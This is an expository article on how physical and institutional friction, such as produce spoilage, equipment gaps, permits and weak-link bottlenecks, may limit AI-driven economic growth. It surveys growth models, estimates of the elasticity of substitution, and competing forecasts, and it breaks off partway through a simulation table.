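# Physical and institutional friction as a limit on AI-driven economic abundance

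## Growth rates, abundance and the kinds of friction

Economic friction is any loss of goods, time or effort that keeps what reaches people below what an economy could produce. Examples include tomatoes that rot in a truck and the two years a factory owner spends waiting for a permit. Friction has become part of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because some forecasters expect cheap machine intelligence to multiply the world's output within a couple of decades. Others answer that someone still has to grow food, drive trucks, sign permits and pour concrete, and that cheap machine intelligence does little to speed up this work.

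### Output and productivity

The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines it as the value of the goods and services that a country's businesses and government produce, less the value of those they use up in production. The sum of all countries' GDP is gross world product, or world output. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes world output both as the number of people in the world times their average income and as the total amount of stuff the world makes in a year, weighted by value. The two are roughly equal because whatever one person spends becomes somebody's income.

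Because GDP subtracts what producers use up, it treats waste oddly. A tomato that rots at the wholesaler's lowers GDP, since it is an input that produced nothing, but one that a household buys and then throws away counts in full.

Productivity compares output with what went into it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, publishes two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity compares output with all the measured inputs together, and its growth is whatever growth in output the inputs do not account for:

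growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

The shares are cost shares, the part of total spending that goes to each input. According to *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, about 60 cents of each dollar in the United States goes to workers and 40 cents to capital. So if output grows 3 percent in a year while capital grows 3 percent and labour 1 percent, the inputs account for 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points of growth, and productivity growth accounts for the remaining 1.2.

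This bookkeeping already distinguishes two ways to reduce tomato losses in transit. If a trader sends the same truck by a better route, more tomatoes arrive with no extra input, so total factor productivity rises. If the trader buys a refrigerated truck, more tomatoes also arrive, but part of the gain is the return on the capital invested in the truck.

### Levels and growth rates

An economy that grows at a rate g for n years becomes (1 + g)ⁿ times as large. People are bad at calculating this in their heads, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first estimating how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year (the fifteenth root of 2 is 1.047). Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent.

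| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times | about 1 billion times |

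Nearly every row of this table has been forecast by someone. The growth in the lower rows is less modest than a passing mention of "double-digit growth" makes it seem. These rows also understate the growth needed in later years, since growth would have to climb from its present rate. Moll and Imas point out that after a slow start, growth must be faster to reach the same level by the same date.

Explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more. The threshold comes from Davidson, who compares it with growth of about 3 percent a year since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add the condition that output must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any previous year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. Sceptics accept the definition too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive)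 Growth* (2023) uses the 30 percent figure but expresses doubt that the world could sustain such growth.

Davidson's definition covers both inventing new technology and putting it to use, and friction arises in putting it to use. Electrification in Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950. It meant replacing steam and water power in factories and wiring individual homes. At ten times the speed, people would have to do all of that physical work in seven years.

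A level gain, unlike faster growth, is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. Suppose that spoilage and delay always take a tenth of what an economy produces, which economists would call a proportional loss. If production grows 3 percent a year, the remaining nine tenths also grows 3 percent a year, so the loss makes people poorer without slowing growth. Removing the loss would give people 1/0.9 times what they received before, or 11 percent more. Spread over five years, that gain would add about two percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to 3 percent. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would add the same 11 percent in under five months.

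Friction can still affect growth, because losses do not always stay proportional to output. *When increasing vegetable production may worsen food availability gaps* reports a simulation of Indian supply chains in which growing more vegetables raised the rate of loss, mainly because produce piled up in storage and expired there. A step that cannot expand along with the others becomes a weak link and can hold down growth.

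### What people mean by abundance

*Making sense of "abundance"* (Axios, 2026) describes two groups that use the word differently. One, inspired by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, means a government that lets people build housing and energy supply. The Niskanen Center, a policy institute, describes this agenda as focused on the core inputs of an economy and the core items in a family's budget, not on increasing the supply of every luxury. The other group means unimaginable wealth from AI. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, co-wrote a book in this vein in 2012, and Elon Musk has spoken of "no scarcity of goods or services" within about five years.

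Taken literally, Musk's version is very demanding. Albert Wenger, on the blog Continuations, distinguishes sufficiency, when the world has enough of something to meet human needs, from abundance, which meets both needs and wants. Wants may have no limit, and if so, no growth rate in the table above would produce abundance. Wenger also complains that the debate confuses what technology could do with what people actually end up with. Friction accounts for much of that gap.

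GDP is an imperfect measure of abundance in either sense. It weights goods by price, so a medicine that becomes nearly free can transform lives while adding little to GDP. Moll and Imas accept that measurement problems may cause GDP to miss some of the welfare gains from AI. GDP does not measure how goods are distributed, either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that "radical abundance" works only if it is "distributed fairly", in remarks quoted by Quartz. GDP also includes food that people buy but never eat. A forecast of 30 percent growth is therefore different from a forecast of abundance, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

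### Five kinds of friction

Sorting losses by what would end them helps in asking how much friction AI could remove. The labels below are provisional and are not standard terms in economics.

- An information loss would disappear if people decided better with the equipment, rules and wants they have now.
- An equipment loss ends only when someone builds or buys something, such as a cold store or an airtight bag.
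- An institutional delay is time or cost that comes from a law, contract or procedure, or from the need for somebody's consent.
- A chosen loss is one that people accept because preventing it would cost them more than it is worth to them.
- The physical floor is the smallest loss, or the shortest time, that natural law or biology allows.

All five can affect one crate of tomatoes between the field and the kitchen. Some of them quite likely will, since *Food loss of perishable produce from farm to retail* put losses on that route in South India at 9.1 to 13.4 percent. Suppose the crate starts in southern Tanzania. Growers there usually pick before ten in the morning to avoid the heat, according to *Climate-Driven Food Loss*, and for buyers from outside the district they pick a day ahead so that the load is ready when the truck arrives. If the truck is a day late and nobody tells the grower,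 the tomatoes soften while they wait. This is an information loss, because a phone call would have let the grower delay picking.

Growers in the area pack tomatoes in disposable wooden boxes, which cost about a dollar, or in bamboo baskets, although experts recommend sturdier packaging that bruises the fruit less. The bruising is an equipment loss if the grower cannot buy better crates, and a chosen loss if the grower could buy them but reckons that a few squashed tomatoes cost less. Researchers cannot tell which it is from a survey that only weighs the spoiled fruit.

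Transport losses also combine different kinds of friction. *Food Loss and Waste Reduction in Specific Fruit and Vegetable Value Chains*, a review of East African studies, lists wooden boxes, poor road access and the lack of cooling among the causes of tomato losses in Uganda. Better roads and cold trucks are physical improvements, but overloading also depends on incentives. *On the Potential of Packaging for Reducing Fruit and Vegetable Losses* describes how overloading crushes the fruit at the bottom, and notes a conflict between maximising profit and minimising losses. A driver who knows exactly how many tomatoes will be crushed may still overload the truck because one full trip pays better than two careful ones, and a better forecast of the losses would not change that decision.

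If a truck carrying a crate of tomatoes is held at a border while an official looks for a missing certificate, the delay is institutional. The shop orders slightly more tomatoes than it expects to sell because empty shelves annoy customers, so the surplus is a chosen loss. If it orders far too many because it misjudged weekend demand, the excess is an information loss. More tomatoes are lost in the kitchen when someone forgets the last three behind the milk.

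Harvested produce keeps respiring, which burns a finite store of starches and sugars, according to NC State Extension. Cooling tomatoes slows this process, but only within limits. UC Davis' *What caused the damage on our grape tomatoes?* advises against storing tomatoes below 10°C as a general rule. In another UC Davis study, fruit kept at about 12.5°C lasted moderately long with acceptable quality, while fruit at 20°C was good but did not keep as long. The biology of the fruit therefore limits how far time-related losses can be reduced. Even a trader with perfect information and equipment has to get the tomatoes eaten before they deteriorate.

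### Deciding better now, inventing later

People in this debate often confuse two questions. The first is how much friction intelligence can remove by making better decisions with the trucks, laws and tomatoes that exist today. The second is how much it can remove later by designing better trucks, persuading people to change the laws and breeding tomatoes that keep longer. Answering "not much" to the first question doesn't settle the second. But the later gains will take time, because people or machines must still build the new trucks, and building them involves frictions of its own.

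The best-known statement of the problem is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on what AI might achieve if all goes well. Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where more pilots are of little use when the planes have run out. He therefore argues for asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

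The essay names five factors that limit intelligence or work alongside it. The first is the speed of the outside world, since experiments on cells and animals take time and often have to be run one after another. The second is missing data. In particle physics, for example, even clever theorists lack the measurements to choose between theories. Third, some systems are intrinsically complex or chaotic, and can be predicted only slightly further ahead even with enormous computing power. Fourth, humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Fifth, physical laws cannot be broken.

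Amodei's list fits the crate of tomatoes fairly well. Physical laws and the speed of the world set a minimum level of friction. Human constraints include institutional delays and unwillingness to change habits. Missing data and chaos limit how much of the loss from poor information better thinking can recover, since nobody can plan around an unforeseeable hailstorm. The list has no separate entry for equipment. That is understandable in an essay whose longest argument concerns biology, but for food and freight the missing cold store may matter more than anything on the list. Erdil and Besiroglu, who take explosive growth seriously, do count land, energy and capital among the inputs that could hold it back.

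Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit progress severely at first, and expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods to replace slow animal experiments. A more optimistic reader might fairly say that nobody knows which bottlenecks would hold in the long run, because no civilisation has ever put this much thought into removing them. But that would not help anyone build a cold store in Tanzania next year.

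Much of what Amodei describes has already happened in intellectual work. Asia Times reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, and remarks that few people expected AI to threaten mathematicians before truck drivers. AI is further behind in physical work. Anthropic's September 2026 account of the American economy gives bathing a patient as an example of what AI cannot do, and its growth scenarios leave out highly capable robots.

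Amodei's point depends only on the scarcity of everything other than intelligence, so it would hold even if intelligence had no ceiling. The AI researcher François Chollet has suggested that intelligence does have one. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he compares increasing intelligence to making a nearly round ball rounder.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) has since put Amodei's phrase into mathematical form. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models a laboratory that must complete many complementary research tasks, some with machines and some with people. A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the laboratory's spending. If that share is 20 percent, machines that are 1 percent better make progress about 0.2 percent faster. As the machines improve at the same tasks, the laboratory spends less of its budget on them and more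 on the tasks that only people can do, so each further improvement speeds up progress by less.

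## How one unimproved task limits total output

Benjamin Jones's laboratory gains less from each improvement in its machines because the tasks left to people do not improve with them. The simplest version of this problem is a shoemaker's. With 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes, the shoemaker can sell 100 pairs. With a million left shoes and 100 right shoes, the shoemaker can still sell only 100 pairs, because output is the smaller of the two numbers:

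pairs = min(left shoes, right shoes)

Economists call goods perfect complements when they are useful only together and in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A spare left shoe is worth nothing without a right one, so making the missing right shoe adds as much value as making a whole pair. Few real production processes are this rigid, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over how closely the whole economy fits this description.

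### O-rings and weak links

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the idea from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. In Kremer's model a product needs n tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is

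y = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, the exponent a (between 0 and 1) sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes.

The qualities of the tasks multiply, so small failures compound quickly. Twenty tasks done at 0.95 quality each yield 36 percent of the full value, and perfecting one of them raises that only to 38 percent. If the other nineteen are already perfect, the same improvement adds five percentage points instead of two, so a remaining flaw reduces output more when the other work is good. Adding workers does not make up for low quality, since Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

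When tasks are done in sequence, a late mistake does more damage than an early one because it also wastes the work already done. In Rembrandt's workshop, an assistant prepared the canvas before Rembrandt painted the face, so a mistake in the face could waste the assistant's work too. Similarly, when a tomato is crushed in the shop, the work of picking and transporting it is wasted.

In Kremer's model, firms can also copy the whole process as often as they like, so twice as many workshops with the same error rate produce twice as much. Errors lower the value of each unit but don't stop production from growing, whereas a fixed stock of right shoes limits how many pairs can be made.

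Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, put a range of cases between these extremes into one formula. (Jones, an economist at Stanford, is not the Benjamin Jones of the laboratory model.) His example is a sock factory in a poor country. Even with instructions for making socks, the project can fail if the owner cannot import knitting machines, find spare parts or thread, rely on the electricity supply, or meet the legal requirements. Jones treats output as a kind of average of all the inputs, and a single number sets how much weight the worst one gets.

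The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose a product needs ten equally important inputs, and the factory has 100 units of each of the first nine but only 10 of the tenth.

| σ | Type of average | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Ordinary average | 91 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 79 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 53 |
| 0.3 | Closer to the minimum | 26 |
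| 0 | Minimum (shoes) | 10 |

Jones expected weak links to explain much of the income gap between rich and poor countries, and in the model they do amplify it. But the effect was often smaller than one might expect, because firms find substitutes for what they lack. Rich countries have more of these substitutes, which is one reason a single failure seldom ruins a project there.

### What happens when some tasks become free

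Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same kind of average to the tasks of a whole economy:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, and α₁ is that task's importance. The elasticity σ measures how much buyers shift toward a task when its relative price falls. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At σ = 0.5, for example, it is −1, so each task enters the sum as one divided by its quantity. Tasks done in huge quantities therefore add almost nothing to the sum, which comes mostly from any task done in a tiny quantity.

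Within a single task, by contrast, machines and people can replace each other completely. A combine harvester can do all the threshing, but extra threshing is a poor substitute for planting.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks, whose present share of total spending is s. To find the new level of output, raise both sides of the equation to the power (σ−1)/σ, which removes the outer exponent. The left side is then Y^((σ−1)/σ), and the right side is a sum with one term per task. In a competitive market each term's fraction of that sum equals the task's cost share. The group that becomes free accounts for s of the sum and the other tasks for 1 − s. As the quantity of the free tasks goes to infinity, their terms go to zero, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Undoing the exponent gives

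new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. An infinite supply of everything software does would raise GDP by 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by 0.9 percent if it is 0.3.

The larger case is cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this is cognitive, so s is one third. At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^0.43, a gain of 19 percent (the paper prints 18). Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would therefore raise output by less than nine years of growth at 2 percent a year.

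The table shows how many times larger output becomes for different values of s and σ.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | No limit |
| 33% (cognitive labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | No limit |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | No limit |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | No limit |

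The blog Conversable Economist reports that Charles Jones's summer 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* gives a 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labour, which it treats as half of all inputs. That matches the 50 percent row at σ = 0.2. The larger free share raises the gain and the lower elasticity reduces it, and the two effects happen to cancel out.

At σ = 0.3, automating 95 percent of tasks has a limited effect on output. Jones and Tonetti's examples of the other 5 percent include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If machines did everything else without limit, output would become 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6, times as large. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of 9 percent a year. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts of future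 growth depend heavily on whether there are any such tasks, because without them output has no cap.

At σ = 1 the exponent becomes infinite, so making any task free, however minor, gives infinite output. Jones and Tonetti treat this as a reason to think that σ is below one, and it is a good argument against σ = 1, since free spell-checking would not make output infinite. But it does little to show that σ is 0.3 rather than 0.8, and the table shows how much the results depend on that difference.

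At low elasticities, a large but finite increase in cognitive work raises output nearly as much as an infinite one. With σ at 0.3, ten times as much cognitive work gives almost the whole 19 percent gain. With σ at 0.75, it makes output 1.8 times as large, about half the output that an infinite amount would give. So if σ is low, the gains from AI should run out long before the machines stop improving.

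A more serious problem is that the formula keeps everything else fixed, including what the displaced workers do. If a machine makes left shoes for nothing, the people who used to make them can make right shoes instead, and the workshop can sell twice as many pairs. If everyone displaced moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.3, free cognitive labour would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19, and making 95 percent of tasks free would multiply output by 72 instead of 3.6. A 72-fold rise over 15 years is 33 percent a year, which counts as explosive growth while it lasts. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their full model, where concentrating labour on fewer tasks raises output. The 72-fold figure is an upper limit, because not every accountant can become an electrician and retraining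 takes years, but how easily people can change jobs may matter as much as σ.

### Evidence that σ is below one

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attribute much of that figure to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that left out how firms choose their capital. Correcting for these problems lowers the average to 0.3. Other recent estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.4 to 0.7.

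Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital-labour figure of 0.7 is an upper bound on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms buy more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them some tasks that people used to do. This reassignment makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it would if the division of tasks stayed fixed. The reasoning is sound within the model, but σ could be below 0.7 and still be well above 0.3.

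Estimates that compare kinds of workers are higher. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, corrects the average elasticity in the published literature from 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States. That range is still below one, but the limit on output varies widely within it. If the elasticity between cognitive and other work were 0.6, free cognitive labour would multiply output by 1.8, and if it were 0.9, by 38, even if nobody changed jobs. Neither set of estimates measures exactly this elasticity, and the difference between the two sets is large enough to change the forecast.

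Computers are probably the best evidence from experience. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Spending on computers shows why. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else and σ is 0.3, buyers use only about 23 percent more of it relative to other things, so its share of spending falls. If σ is above one, they buy more than twice as much and the share rises. In the United States, the share of business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The fall is stronger evidence because computers took over new tasks during those years, which should have raised their share. However, this is the history of only one technology, which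 has always needed people to use it.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, US businesses would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. Growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines, because the weak links soon limited the gains from better machines on an unchanged set of tasks. However, this result assumes σ = 0.3 (at σ = 0.1 the loss is 57 percent), so it is not independent evidence for a low σ. It also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between how quickly machines improved at their tasks and how quickly people improved at theirs would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear.

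### Designing out the scarce step

The longer people have to reorganise production, the less essential any particular step becomes. A tomato grower without a refrigerated truck cannot send fresh fruit any further this week, but within a few years somebody could build a cannery beside the field, and canned tomatoes don't need to be kept cold. An elasticity of substitution estimated from yearly changes may therefore be too low for a forecast that covers decades.

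Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this by treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks, as when farmers moved from hand tools to an ox and plough, and later to a satellite-guided tractor. The soil still has to be tilled, but tilling is no longer slow. Their model leaves out invention aimed at the slowest task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks alike, whereas in practice whoever fixed the worst bottleneck would earn the most. Coey adds that machines often help people with a task without taking it over, so even the tasks left to people could speed up.

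These criticisms are fair, but the incentive to fix bottlenecks is old. Manufacturers have been trying to remove them for 150 years, during which US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year. Directed invention may be part of how the economy kept up that pace. Coey's point would imply much faster growth only if AI were better at removing bottlenecks than earlier inventors were, which is possible, but the criticism alone does not establish it.

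Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further and argues that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers by about the end of this decade, and most remaining limits to be things like energy. That shift would change how fast the scarce input can grow, since robots might build power stations quickly, while the number of nurses grows slowly. But σ would still determine how severely a scarce input holds back the rest, whether the input is nurses or power stations.

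The elasticity can also fall as AI improves. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* responds to an argument that remote work substitutes so easily for in-person work that abundant AI remote workers could raise output enormously. It argues that an elasticity measured across the whole economy today cannot rule out a bottleneck. A company can replace one business trip after another with video calls, and each replacement makes the two kinds of work look interchangeable. Eventually only the trips where someone has to repair a pump remain, and an average over today's easy replacements is a poor guide to how easily remote work could replace those.

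### Restrepo's bottleneck work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines bottlenecks in a way that does not depend on any particular value of σ. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and logistics, while supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, and academic economics.

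Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than that of a weak link. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, a task that stays fixed caps output. When σ is one or somewhat higher, output can keep growing, but Restrepo still counts the fixed task as a bottleneck because each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Calling logistics a bottleneck in this sense does not by itself imply that it will stop growth.

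Restrepo then assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines will therefore eventually work on every bottleneck task, possibly alongside people. If only people did one of these tasks, the amount they did would stay fixed while machines did ever more of the others, and moving some computing power to that task would raise output. Output eventually grows as fast as computing power.

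Restrepo covers physical work in one short paragraph, assuming that computers can control suitable machines and counting energy and computing power as a single resource. These assumptions leave out much of what makes freight and farming slow. In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that scarce materials, space and energy may still limit growth, because replacing workers does not replace those. They also point out an error in the other direction, since growth may not require machines to do every task, only a set of tasks sufficient to keep output rising.

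Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is that tasks easy for people, such as walking and gripping, are hard for machines. In Bara's example, the economy needs cognitive and physical work in equal measure, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows about 22 percent a year, machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Bara calls these inputs rough estimates, and the delay depends heavily on them. If computing power doubled every year, machines could take over the physical work after 27 years.

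Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing power can automate. These tasks do not cap output in the example because it assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly one. With half the weight on physical work and a fixed workforce, output grows half as fast as computing power. At σ = 0.3, the same workforce would cap output.

### Proportional losses and essential inputs

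If a constant fraction of output is lost, people receive less, but the amount they receive still grows as fast as output. The same is true of several such losses in a row, because the fractions left after each loss multiply together, as task qualities do in Kremer's model.

The level of output can fall by more than the original loss. In Charles Jones's model, producers use one another's output, as when a power company needs steel and a steelworks needs power. Less output this year means fewer materials and less new equipment next year, which lowers output again. With materials worth half of gross output and capital earning a third of the rest, the total effect is the original loss compounded three times. If every producer lost 10 percent of its output, GDP would eventually be 27 percent lower, since 0.9³ is 0.73. Losses of food that nobody uses to make anything else would have a much smaller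 knock-on effect.

Suppose an essential input cannot grow while every other input expands without limit. If the fixed input's present cost share is f, the same reasoning as before implies that output approaches a ceiling of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's level. With a 10 percent cost share, that ceiling would be 2.7 times today's output at σ = 0.3, and 10 times at σ = 0.5.

The next table compares the two cases when everything else grows at 30 percent a year. The fixed input starts with a cost share of 10 percent, and σ is 0.5.

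| Year | All other inputs | What people receive after a 10% loss | Output with one fixed input | Growth that year with the fixed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 21% |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | 6.1 | 12% |
| 15 | 51 | 46 | 8.5 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 190 | 171 | 9.5 | 1.4% |

For the first few years, an observer could easily confuse a bottleneck with a proportional loss. Growth with the fixed input averages 24 percent a year until year 5, which looks like a boom with minor supply problems. Prices give a clearer warning, as the fixed input's share of spending rises from 10 percent to 85 percent by year 15. A rising share of spending on a friction therefore suggests a bottleneck, while a steady share suggests a proportional loss.

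Few inputs are fixed forever. If the scarce input can grow at 5 percent a year while the others grow faster, output eventually grows at 5 percent too. If cold stores or freight capacity are the scarce input, long-run output growth therefore depends on how fast people or machines can build more of them.

A proportional loss of output lowers the growth rate in one important case, when machines do all the work, including making more machines. Output then depends on capital alone, and lost output cannot become new capital. Suppose capital produces output worth 80 percent of its own value each year, owners reinvest half of that output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out. The economy grows at 35 percent a year. Losing a tenth of output lowers that to 31 percent, and the difference compounds every year.

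A delay can lower output without changing its growth rate. If every factory waits two years for a permit, output follows the same path two years late, which lowers it by about 6 percent in an economy growing at 3 percent a year and by 41 percent in one growing at 30 percent. But if the permit office can approve only a hundred factories a year, however many apply, the queue lengthens every year and the office becomes the task that limits total output.

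## Growth forecasts with and without bottlenecks

A scarce task holds back growth until machines can do it, and much of the disagreement between growth forecasts is about how soon that will happen. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, is at the high end, advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, though the phrase would also fit an economy that doubles every five years, which takes only 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent a year "and beyond" in the decade ahead, and Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by 2040. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent.

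Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute at Amodei's company, covers almost the whole range with three scenarios and assigns them no probabilities.

| Source | Growth per year | When |
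|---|---|---|
| Douglas | "Doublings" | 2030s |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | Decade from 2024 |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% | By 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% | 2030 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | No date given |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | Nearly 10% | 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.4% | 2030 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years |
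| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2.5% | 2075 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2.4% | 2030 |

Most of these figures are for the United States or for rich countries, whereas explosive growth refers to world output. Even 30 percent growth in the United States would not count as explosive growth if the rest of the world kept growing at the same rate as before.

Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win this bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2032.

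### From automated research to explosive growth

The sceptics accept the theory behind the high forecasts. Moll and Imas write that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits, and that a slightly extended textbook model produces explosive growth with unremarkable-looking parameter values.

The argument starts with ideas, which economists regard as the source of long-run growth. With the values that Jones and Tonetti use, the stock of ideas grows at the rate

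growth rate of ideas = q × R / Q³

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research and q is a constant. The cube means that ideas get harder to find. Once the stock has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Human researchers cannot multiply like that for long. But if machines can do research, the amount of research can grow with the economy, and a loop forms:

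1. New ideas make machines more productive.
2. Firms give machines more tasks. They switch when a machine's advantage in productivity over a worker outweighs any difference in cost.
3. Output rises, and with it the amount that society can spend on machines and research.
4. More research produces more ideas.

While people still do some essential tasks, the slow growth of human labour limits how fast output can grow. Once machines do every task, this limit disappears, and better machines raise the growth rate of output as well as its level. Suppose society reinvests a fifth of its output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces 40 percent of its own value a year, the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If it produces 80 percent, growth rises to 11 percent, and at 160 percent, growth reaches 27 percent.

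Davidson in 2021 and Erdil and Besiroglu in 2023 raised the possibility of explosive growth by this route. Charles Jones, now the best-known advocate of the weak-links argument, also raised it in a 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The paper found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might prevent such an explosion.

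### The Jones and Tonetti simulations

Jones and Tonetti include the weak links when they run this loop. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3 and choose the other inputs to match US history since 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. By 2023 machines did 81 percent. Each year the model economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of capital wears out and the population grows by 1 percent. People become 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection".

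The main uncertainty is how fast machines improve, so the model is run with two different rates. One is the rate for US private business as a whole, and the other assumes that every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
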